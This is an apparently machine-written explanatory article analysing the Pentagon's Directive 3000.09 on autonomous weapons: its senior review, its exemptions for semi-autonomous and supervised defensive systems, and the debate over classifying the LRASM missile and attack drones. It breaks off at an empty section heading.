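# Exemptions and waivers from the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

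## What the senior review is and which weapons it is meant to catch

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09, is the US military's internal policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version on January 25, 2023. Its best-known requirement is a senior review, in which three high officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the department formally develops them, and three must approve again before forces receive them for operational use. The directive also exempts four kinds of weapon from that review, leaves several others outside its scope, and allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review when a military need is urgent. How many weapons the review catches depends on how broadly these exceptions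 apply, which depends largely on a few definitions.

### What a directive is, and why the Pentagon wrote this one

Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the rulebook for such documents, directives set policy, assign responsibilities and delegate authority, and only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can sign one on a subject that needs their direct oversight. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.) A directive binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. The department's leaders can rewrite it because it is department policy, not a statute passed by Congress.

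Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary, signed the original policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and it came two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released their own report. The Pentagon's stated purpose was the fairly narrow one of assigning responsibilities and reducing the chance and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack.

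Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes two opposite misreadings of the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch called it a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it was set to expire on November 21, 2022, but Kahn points out that Pentagon directives routinely had expiry dates. Inside the department, some leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated its successor line by line for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In that annotation, *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023) notes that the old directive described a review without making clear where a program should go to start one.

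The 2023 reissue was mostly meant to clear this up. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes it to changes in the department and in the world, and to a rule that directives be renewed periodically. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The article reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flow chart, a set of ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviewers.

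Most of that can fairly be called "clarification," but Scharre identifies several changes of substance. The 2023 text tightened the policy by requiring limits on where a weapon may fight, in addition to how long, and by describing which modifications need a fresh review. It also loosened the policy by exempting some supervised defensive weapons that would have needed senior approval before. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. The Pentagon had published no replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is still in force.

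### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon that steers itself towards a target somebody else has picked does not count as selecting it, however sophisticated its guidance.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The people who launch it know what kind of target it will attack, but they do not pick the particular radar.

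The department intends a semi-autonomous weapon system to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A common example, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also uses, is the "fire and forget" guided missile: a person chooses the target and launches, and the missile homes in without further help. A semi-autonomous weapon may itself find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. A specific target group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model. Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group", new in 2023, the most significant clarification in the document, because it fixes how much a weapon can do alone and still count as semi-autonomous.

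An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Aegis combat system on US Navy warships can work this way against incoming missiles. Supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, although public discussion often contrasts a human "on the loop" with full autonomy. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it would attack unless somebody stopped it, and semi-autonomous if it cannot attack until somebody chooses the target.

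These definitions do not use the words "lethal" or "artificial intelligence". The policy covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and a simple radar-seeking weapon with no machine learning can be autonomous while a missile with an advanced image-recognition seeker is not. Weapons that use AI must meet extra requirements, such as consistency with the department's AI ethical principles, but the use of AI does not determine whether a weapon needs the senior review.

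### The two approvals

Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research and engineering under secretary, and the other two decide again. All three officials must approve at each stage. In 2012 a single under secretary handled acquisition, technology and logistics and took part in both decisions. The Pentagon split that office in two in 2018, and the 2023 directive assigned each of the two new under secretaries to one stage.

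Elbridge Colby is the under secretary for policy. PBS News, in *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026), identified him as a defense under secretary in September 2026, and Newsroom America listed him in the policy post in mid-November. The post has one of the three votes in the review, but it matters more than that because requests for review go to its office.

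A weapon that gets this approval must still meet the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition rules. If the department will develop the weapon and then field it, the weapon needs one review before development and another before fielding. The wording of this rule seems to imply that a weapon bought ready-made needs only the review before fielding.

The reviewers work from a list of points at each stage. Grouped by subject, the 2023 directive requires them to verify the following:

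| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the way they plan to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training allow this, and allow lawful use |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intends, or else break off or get further operator input | No separate item |
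| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for this risk | No separate item |
| Failure | The design reduces the probability and consequences of failure, including through safety features and protection against tampering and hacking | These protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed it in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
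| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles and strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

At the first stage the officials mostly judge a design and plans, and at the second they judge results. The exceptions are the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets, which are listed separately only at the first stage. For time and area this probably makes little difference, because the directive's general policy imposes the same limits on every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, reviewed or not. Scharre concludes from that policy that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded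 in time and geography. The general policy has no equally direct rule on risk to non-targets, although the law of war and the requirements on failure bear on it.

Most of these points leave a lot to the officials' discretion. The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of the policy. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. The phrase requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive attaches no number to "acceptable", but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on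 minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. In the senior review, three named officials must therefore examine the evidence and put their authority behind a decision, without a fixed pass mark to apply.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Approval covers the weapon the officials examined and only those later variants that stay close to it. A variant needs a new review, at both stages, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Suppose the officials approved a drone that hunts radar transmitters on warships in the open sea. A routine software patch would presumably stay within that approval. New software for hunting armored vehicles near towns would change both the targets and the environment, so the drone would need a new review even if its airframe and warhead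 stayed the same.

If engineers add an autonomous mode to an older weapon that never went through a review, the modified version also needs senior approval unless one of the exemptions applies. Kahn stresses that this holds even if the original has been in service for years. The rule's weak point is that the directive does not define "substantially". Software changes often and in small steps, so somebody has to notice when the updates add up to a different weapon.

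### What happens before the gates

The 2023 directive, unlike the 2012 version, defines the two points at which approval is required, the start of formal development and fielding. For major defense acquisition programs, the Pentagon's largest, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision point where a program moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. For all other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that marks the end of the technology maturation phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, or putting it into such use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments.

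Much work can therefore take place before any senior official has to approve it. A military laboratory could build a prototype drone that selects its own targets, fly it against old vehicles on a test range and take it to a large exercise without reaching either stage of the senior review. The rest of the directive, including its rules on human judgment and safety, would still apply because it covers design, development and testing.

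There is a reasonable case for holding the reviews at these points. The first review requires test plans, a preliminary legal opinion and a concept for using the weapon, and an early experiment may have none of these. Requiring three busy senior Pentagon officials to approve every experiment would also slow down the research that shows whether such weapons can be made safe. The drawback is that the officials first see a weapon after a service has settled on a basic design and spent money on it, when refusing is harder than it would have been a few years earlier.

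The definition of fielding explicitly includes prototyping efforts and applies whatever acquisition method the department uses, so a commander who takes a prototype into a real operation has fielded it. The first approval is harder to locate for weapons that the Pentagon buys through its faster procedures, which may have no technology maturation phase to mark the point where it is due. For those weapons, the second approval is probably the more dependable check.

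### What the review leaves out and what remains

The directive includes a one-page flow chart to help officials work out whether a proposed weapon needs the review. It has four yes-or-no questions, and the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition route if the answer to any of them is yes. One question is whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon or the department intends it only for semi-autonomous use. Two others are about supervised anti-materiel weapons, the first for those defending crewed platforms or occupied installations and the second for those defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels. The remaining question is whether the weapon applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior reviewers, and if they do not approve it, the final box reads "Do not develop or field the system."

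The chart is a simplification, and the waiver does not appear on it. In full, the ways around the review are these:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons:** these are exempt so long as they have no mode in which the department intends them to function as autonomous weapons.
- **Supervised defense of people:** operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people) and provide local defense of occupied installations or crewed platforms against attacks that leave little time to react or that come in overwhelming numbers.
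- **Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles:** operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they select only materiel targets and defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic force:** autonomous weapons are exempt when they use only this kind of force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against materiel targets.
- **Scope exclusions:** the directive does not apply at all to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons.
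- **Waiver:** in cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review.

Steve Feinberg is the Deputy Secretary (Department of War, *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base*). A weapon exempt from the senior review is still subject to the rest of the directive, including its testing requirements, while none of the directive applies to a weapon outside its scope.

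Once the exemptions are set aside, the senior review covers three kinds of autonomous weapons: those that select people as targets, even if an operator supervises them and the force is non-lethal; those that use lethal or kinetic force with no operator able to step in; and supervised weapons that use such force to attack rather than defend. If an American company offered the Pentagon a new weapon like the Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radars, none of the four exemptions would obviously fit it.

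Even a weapon that needs senior review can be approved, because the directive bans no category of weapon. Horowitz said so when the Pentagon released the 2023 text, and the Congressional Research Service says, contrary to what it calls "a number of news reports," that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. A particular weapon can still fail the directive's conditions, for instance because nobody can limit where it will fight. The directive gives named officials the power to authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, so Just Security goes too far when it says that a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize their deployment. The text doesn't show whether officials have used that power. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior defense officials had not publicly confirmed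 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

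## Homing missiles and attack drones: the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the broadest of the four. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the 2023 directive applies whatever kind of force the weapon uses, and unlike the exemptions for supervised weapons, it is not limited to defense or to attacks on equipment. It also doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon after launch. A missile that kills people hundreds of kilometers from the crew that fired it can therefore skip the senior review if it meets the glossary's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and has no mode of operation in which the department intends it to work as an autonomous one. The main difficulty is the definition for homing missiles and the rule about modes for attack drones.

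### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

Under the glossary's definition, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must make "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups," but almost everything else can be automatic. Suppose a drone's software spots four vehicles in a field, labels two of them as missile launchers and shows them to its operator. The operator taps one, and the software follows it, waits for a clear approach and steers the drone into it. This drone is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it attacked whichever launcher its software ranked highest, without waiting for the tap. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or how much they must know.

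The 2023 rewrite slightly changed the meaning of "target selection". In 2012 the Department of Defense defined it as "the determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. The current definition is "the identification" of a target "for engagement". That is closer to recognition, and elsewhere the glossary allows the weapon itself to handle "identifying potential targets". Presumably the words "potential" and "for engagement" separate the two tasks, so that software may recognize a ship as a possible target but a person has to mark it for attack. But the older wording made that distinction clearer for a missile built to recognize a ship and then hit it.

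The easy cases are weapons that lock on before launch. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile points its infrared seeker at a tank, checks that the seeker has locked on, and fires. A history by CNAS (2021), the think tank where Scharre works, describes early homing weapons such as the SWOD-9 Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that the US Navy used against ships in 1945, and the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile, which first saw combat in 1958.

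Lock-on-after-launch munitions are harder to classify. The target is still out of the seeker's range when the crew fires, so the weapon has to find it later, possibly without an operator watching. Under the glossary, such a weapon is semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are ones an operator selected. The basket is the area of sea, ground or sky in which the seeker can detect a target when it switches on. The glossary sets no minimum probability, so a weapon could qualify even if the highest achievable probability is fairly low. Because the test concerns tactics, a missile's status depends on what its crew knows and does before firing as well as on its electronics.

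### How the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile finds a ship

Much of the public argument about this definition has concerned the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), a stealthy cruise missile that Lockheed Martin makes for the US Navy and Air Force. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed it with the Office of Naval Research. They wanted a missile that could hit a warship from beyond the reach of its defenses and depend less on radar planes, data links and GPS, which an enemy may jam or shoot down.

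DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) describes the prototype's first test, on August 27, 2013. A B-1 bomber released the missile over a range off southern California. The missile followed a pre-planned route, switched to autonomous guidance about halfway, detected on its own a moving, uncrewed 260-foot ship, and hit the intended spot on it with an inert warhead. Markoff's New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (2014) gave a more alarming account of the same flight, in which the missile cut communication with its operators at the halfway point and "decided which of three ships to attack". DARPA's announcement does not mention the other two ships or the lost contact.

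Little public information is available about the missile's sensors. According to DSIAC's *Anti-ship Cruise Missile Tracks Target’s Radar Using Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a press article that a Pentagon information center reposted, a passive sensor on the missile constantly monitors for ships' radar signals. Defense Media Network says the missile has a real-time data link, and Lockheed's program manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its avionics would permit "man-in-the-loop" guidance in the final phase. A person could then correct the missile in flight, or perhaps confirm its target. But the military wanted this missile for situations in which links fail, so its classification can't depend on a working link.

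DARPA's 2013 announcement called the missile "autonomous". A later page, DARPA's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*, calls it "semi-autonomous", as does the Navy. The design may not have changed, since engineers commonly use "autonomous" for any guidance that works without a pilot, while the directive reserves the word for weapons that select their own targets. The choice of word matters because the 2012 directive was already in force when the missile became a formal Navy program in February 2014, and it exempted semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review.

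### Who chose the ship?

The Pentagon's public descriptions use the label "semi-autonomous" without explaining why it applies. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the Navy command that buys the missile, says only that "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" let it use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". The glossary suggests what the reasoning would be. A crew learns that a particular enemy warship is in a certain area, decides to sink it and fires. The missile then looks for that ship. It may have to tell the ship from others nearby, but on this view it is carrying out a selection that a person has already made.

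Mark Gubrud (2015), a physicist who argues for arms control on robotic weapons, disputed this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. At a DARPA event in December 2013, he had asked officials whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. The Pentagon later confirmed to Markoff that it classified the missile as semi-autonomous. Gubrud objected partly because nobody had explained what selecting a target consists of. An operator might specify a ship by name, type, location, appearance or behavior, and each leaves a different amount of work to the missile.

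Gubrud's more basic objection is that a machine makes the decision to attack. As the missile approaches a ship it has never encountered, its sensors collect radar and infrared signals, which weather, viewing angle and enemy countermeasures can distort. Its computers score how well those signals match stored data, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set that threshold high, but they can't require certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. If a weapon does what its operators wanted, Gubrud writes, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." Gubrud concludes that any system operating without further human intervention should count as autonomous.

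Scharre and Horowitz replied that the definition should focus on the person's decision. According to Gubrud, they preferred to describe semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged", and to avoid the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. They also pointed to a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the noise of ships' propellers. If such weapons are autonomous, they argued, militaries have used autonomous weapons for some eighty years and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". In an essay for Just Security, Scharre argued that selecting and engaging specific targets is "precisely the right place to focus attention", and noted that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had singled out the same function.

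Gubrud seems right that a missile that accepts one ship and rejects another is making a judgment that can be wrong, even if that judgment is called "guidance." But the same is true of the propeller-seeking torpedo, and Gubrud accepts that nobody could plausibly ban every existing weapon that works this way. Gubrud's proposal in the *Bulletin* is to call them all autonomous and then list the kinds that a treaty would permit or restrict. Both sides would therefore treat some homing weapons leniently, but they disagree about LRASM, which Gubrud would ban outright.

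The directive's wording also lets the Pentagon concede part of Gubrud's point. It defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon by intent, as one that "is intended to" engage only selected targets. One missile could fit both definitions. Paragraph 1.2.c resolves the overlap by removing from the senior review any system that the department intends to use in one of the four exempt ways. The Pentagon could therefore admit that LRASM can pick a ship for itself and still exempt it.

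A comparison with the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, shows how much depends on the way a crew uses LRASM. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained in 2022 that the Harpy can circle an area for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and that its manufacturer openly calls it autonomous. LRASM also matches signals against stored data, but the people who launch it are supposed to know which ship it will hit. A crew that fired LRASM into an area where it only suspected there was a destroyer would be using it much like a Harpy. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing such use unless the senior reviewers have approved it.

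### A worked example: twenty minutes at sea

The calculation below illustrates what "maximize the probability" can mean in practice. Its numbers are invented, although 300 km is within LRASM's reported range of more than 200 miles.

A crew locates an enemy warship 300 km away and fires a missile that flies at 900 km/h and takes 20 minutes to get there. In that time, a ship at 30 knots (55.6 km/h) can travel about 18.5 km, so it may be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers π × 18.5², or about 1,075 square kilometers. If there is on average one other ship per 1,000 square kilometers, the circle will contain an average of 1.075 other ships. If those ships are located at random and independently of each other, the chance that the circle contains none is e^(−1.075), or about 34%, so in roughly two cases out of three the area the missile may have to search contains at least one ship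 that nobody selected.

This assumes that the crew knew the ship's exact position at the moment of firing, that the missile flew straight there, that the ship could have gone in any direction, and that the missile has to search the whole circle. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Search area (sq km) | Other ships expected | Chance of no other ship |
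|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,075 | 1.08 | 34% |
| The ship's position was already 10 minutes old at launch | 2,420 | 2.42 | 9% |
| The missile receives a new position 10 minutes before arrival | 269 | 0.27 | 76% |
| The missile receives a new position 5 minutes before arrival | 67 | 0.07 | 93% |
| The crew knows the ship's heading to within a quarter of the circle | 269 | 0.27 | 76% |
| The waters hold five other ships per 1,000 sq km | 1,075 | 5.38 | 0.5% |
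| The seeker reliably rejects nine in ten of the other ships | 1,075 | 0.11 | 90% |

Late updates help so much because the area grows with the square of the time. Cutting the delay from 20 minutes to 5 divides the area by sixteen. Narrowing the search without new information helps much less. If the missile looked only within 5 km of the warship's last known position, the chance of finding no other ship there would rise to 92%. But if the warship were equally likely to be anywhere in the full circle, the chance of finding it would be only 7%.

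In practice, merchant ships bunch together in shipping lanes, warships sail with escorts, and a missile that detours around air defenses arrives later. A seeker also covers only part of the circle at any moment. Even if another ship is in the area, the missile may correctly reject it.

The last row of the table bears on the dispute with Gubrud. The glossary requires tactics that keep unselected "targets" out of the seeker's basket, but it doesn't specify whether a cruise liner counts as a target if the seeker would recognize and ignore it. If it doesn't count, a good recognition system can raise the probability from 34% to 90% without the crew doing anything differently. The missile may well be safer as a result, but its classification as semi-autonomous would then depend on software telling one ship from another, which is the function that Gubrud thinks makes it autonomous.

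The glossary requires the highest achievable chance of a clear search area but sets no minimum. A crew that fired with a 34% chance might therefore satisfy it if no better information was available, while a crew that ignored an available update and fired at 76% might not. The weapon's classification would not restrain the first crew, though other rules would, above all the law of war and the crew's own rules of engagement.

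### When a group stops being specific

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, and let the weapon choose among its members, because the glossary allows it to prioritize selected targets. In the story of the three ships, the missile was semi-autonomous if operators had selected all three as a group, whichever one it picked, or if they had selected one and the missile recognized it. It was acting as an autonomous weapon under the directive only if they had left it to find some suitable ship.

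Until 2023 the directive left "specific target group" undefined, which made it hard to answer Gubrud's worry that definitions could be stretched. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the new text with Harvard's clinic that year, complained that it "does not remove ambiguity surrounding key terms". That seems too harsh for this term, since a drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model now plainly falls outside the semi-autonomous category. The complaint is fairer about what happens to a group after someone has selected it.

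A 2026 Just Security article describes a test case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up and the tanks have taken cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the Pentagon should clarify this.

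The answer probably depends on whether the attackers can still identify a tank under a tree as one the operator selected. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each vehicle to its hiding place and passes on the positions, the attackers are still pursuing the selected group. If the swarm has only the old location and a picture of the tanks, it will attack any tank of that kind in the area, including one from a unit that nobody had seen. It would in effect be engaging a type of target within a boundary, and the definition excludes types. An operator could fix this by looking at the new images and selecting the targets again, if the communications link still worked.

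### Drones with an autonomous mode

Many attack drones have several modes of attack that someone can switch between by changing a setting, whereas a missile like LRASM has only one. Whether these drones are exempt therefore depends on the exemption's condition about autonomous modes, which Scharre notes was new in 2023. A drone meant to choose its own targets on just one mission in 100, and to wait for an operator's approval on the rest, needs the senior review before formal development unless its autonomous mode fits another exemption. An attack mode generally would not, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover defense.

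It is sensible to judge the weapon by its most autonomous mode. Once forces have the drone, a commander or operator in the field chooses the mode, possibly under fire and with the radio link failing. The three officials would have no later opportunity to examine the autonomous mode, and tests of the ordinary mode might reveal little about it.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, show how hard it can be for outsiders to apply the rule. According to Just Security, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks in swarms, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, which describes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, an operator must make the final call on whether to attack,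 as with a semi-autonomous weapon. If the military bought the drone for use only in this second way, the drone needs no senior review, but it does need one if the military also intended to use the marketed mode.

The Switchblade 600, from another American company, AeroVironment, is a simpler case. Operators largely piloted the earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, when the drone could keep pursuing its selected target even if the connection broke. Losing the connection at that stage doesn't make the drone autonomous under the directive, because the operator has already selected the target.

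Just Security describes semi-autonomous weapons as ones that "can" engage only selected targets, which would make the Altius hard to place in that category, but the directive's wording is "is intended to only engage". Its drafters had some reason to test intention. Every lock-on-after-launch missile can hit a ship that nobody chose, so a test of capability alone would send a large part of the existing arsenal to the senior reviewers. The problem would be worse with drones, because a camera, a processor and image-recognition software are most of what a drone needs to choose targets, and a programmer can add the rest.

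That last fact is also the best argument against the intention test. Gubrud wrote in 2015 that weapons which "only need a human to say 'Go'" could readily be changed to work without that command. Intentions can change faster than hardware, and an outsider can't determine them by inspecting the drone. The directive doesn't specify whose intention counts, though it is presumably the department's, as recorded by the office buying the weapon.

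If the Pentagon has exempted a drone as semi-autonomous, an update that improves its recognition of camouflaged vehicles doesn't change its status, provided the drone still waits for an operator to select a target. An update that lets the drone choose a replacement when the selected vehicle has disappeared creates an autonomous mode, even if the engineers call it a backup, and the drone then needs the senior review. A third update might install the code for choosing replacements but leave it locked, perhaps because the manufacturer sells the same software to a foreign customer. Under the directive's wording, the drone is still exempt despite the added capability, because nobody in the department intends to use the locked function. Unlocking the function would require approval, although doing so might take only seconds.

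In 2022, CSIS asked whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would send a weapon back through the whole review, and warned that this could make the process "an insurmountable one". It proposed that the officials approve the procedures for collecting new data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would trigger another review. The 2023 directive adopted a looser test, under which an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if it changes substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval, so their developers can retrain the software as often as they like, as long as an operator still selects the targets. But retraining may change which vehicles the software shows the operator, and therefore which ones the operator selects. Horowitz, defending the directive in War on the Rocks in 2025, stressed that semi-autonomous weapons must also go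 through its testing and evaluation process. The Pentagon must rely on that process, rather than the senior review, to catch a bad update of this kind.

### When the link fails

The 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be "designed such that, in the event of degraded or lost communications," they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen.

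The 2023 text dropped that sentence, but in most cases the new rule about modes has the same effect. If engineers design a drone to pick its own targets whenever an enemy jams its radio, the department intends it to act autonomously in that mode, and the drone needs the senior review. The new rule is also broader, since it applies to weapons on crewed platforms and to every reason for switching modes. But it covers only intended behavior, whereas the old sentence required a design that would prevent the behavior whether or not anyone intended it. A drone that might accidentally select a new target after losing its link now falls under the directive's general requirements to minimize failures, which list "communications degradation" as a possible cause.

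The change matters more because jamming is routine in Ukraine, so drones often lose their links. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones had software that let them adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate on impact. The Pentagon's directive doesn't govern Ukrainian weapons, but an American drone that worked this way would probably be semi-autonomous if each target group was as specific as the aircraft parked on one airfield.

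Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly goes further and can find, select and attack targets where no radio control is possible. An American drone with that ability would need the senior review. It is less clear how much the V2U does without people. CSIS's 2026 paper calls it "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest.

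### Software that chooses for the missile

In the same CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include any software agent that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. They argue that people still read the directive as if autonomy resided in the missile or drone itself. Military software can already combine reports from many sensors, and Bondar and Mande expect it soon to assign targets and decide when to strike without an operator.

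This proposal points to a possible gap in the semi-autonomous exemption. The glossary requires that an operator select the target, and it defines an operator as a person. Scharre commented on that definition that there was "no need to worry about bots controlling bots". Under that wording, a missile loses its exemption if software alone picks its targets. But if a command system chose a ship and sent its coordinates to a missile, somebody who examined only the missile might call it semi-autonomous because it attacked the target it received. To apply the definition correctly, the people classifying the missile must also examine the system that sends it targets, which Bondar and Mande's proposal would require.

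It would do less about a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The glossary expressly lets semi-autonomous weapons cue potential targets to operators, so an officer who accepts forty recommendations in an hour counts as having selected forty targets. The introduction to ChinaTalk's 2026 interview with Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, said the real danger was less killer drones than "generals over-trusting their dashboards". In an email published by Etopia News (2015), Gubrud argued that the arms race in autonomous weapons "consists almost entirely" of things that fit the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous.

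Gubrud suggested in the *Bulletin* requiring an accountable operator to act deliberately each time a weapon is about to engage, including when somebody has to judge whether the object on the sensor is the selected target. The rule would also require an encrypted record of that decision and the data behind it. The 2023 directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require a record of each selection. Under Gubrud's rule, LRASM would need a working data link in the last minutes of flight, and an enemy could stop the attack by jamming that link.

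## Phalanx, Patriot and counter-drone weapons: supervised defense of bases, ships and drones

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons requires a person to choose the target. Two other exemptions cover weapons that select targets automatically and fire unless somebody stops them. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) of the 2023 directive applies when such a weapon protects people on a base, a ship or another crewed platform, and paragraph 1.2.d.(3) applies when it protects a drone. The US military has used defensive weapons like these for decades, and they have stopped enemy missiles but also killed friendly aircrew.

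### The conditions for protecting people

A weapon must meet five conditions to qualify under paragraph 1.2.d.(2). First, an operator must supervise it. Under the Department of Defense glossary, the operator must be able to stop an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", so an off switch that worked only while the software ran normally would presumably not be enough. Second, the weapon must select only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.

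The weapon must also provide "local defense". The directive sets no distance for this, but the phrase clearly excludes a weapon that searches for enemies far from whatever it protects. Fourth, the weapon must intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which roughly means fast or massed attacks, though the glossary defines neither term. The words "intercept" and "attempted" suggest that the attack must already be under way, so a weapon meant to destroy missile launchers before they fire would not qualify.

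Finally, there must be people in the place or vehicle under attack. An installation must have personnel, and its defense must be "static", which presumably means the weapon protects a fixed place. A platform, such as a ship or an armored vehicle, can move but must have people on board. Soldiers camped in an open field are a harder case, since they are neither on a platform nor obviously in an installation.

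A gun that protects a barracks from mortar shells would meet all five conditions. If the Army mounted the same gun on a truck and sent it ahead of an advance to destroy enemy vehicles, the gun would no longer be intercepting attacks or providing local defense. A version built for that purpose would need the senior review.

### Seconds to stop a missile

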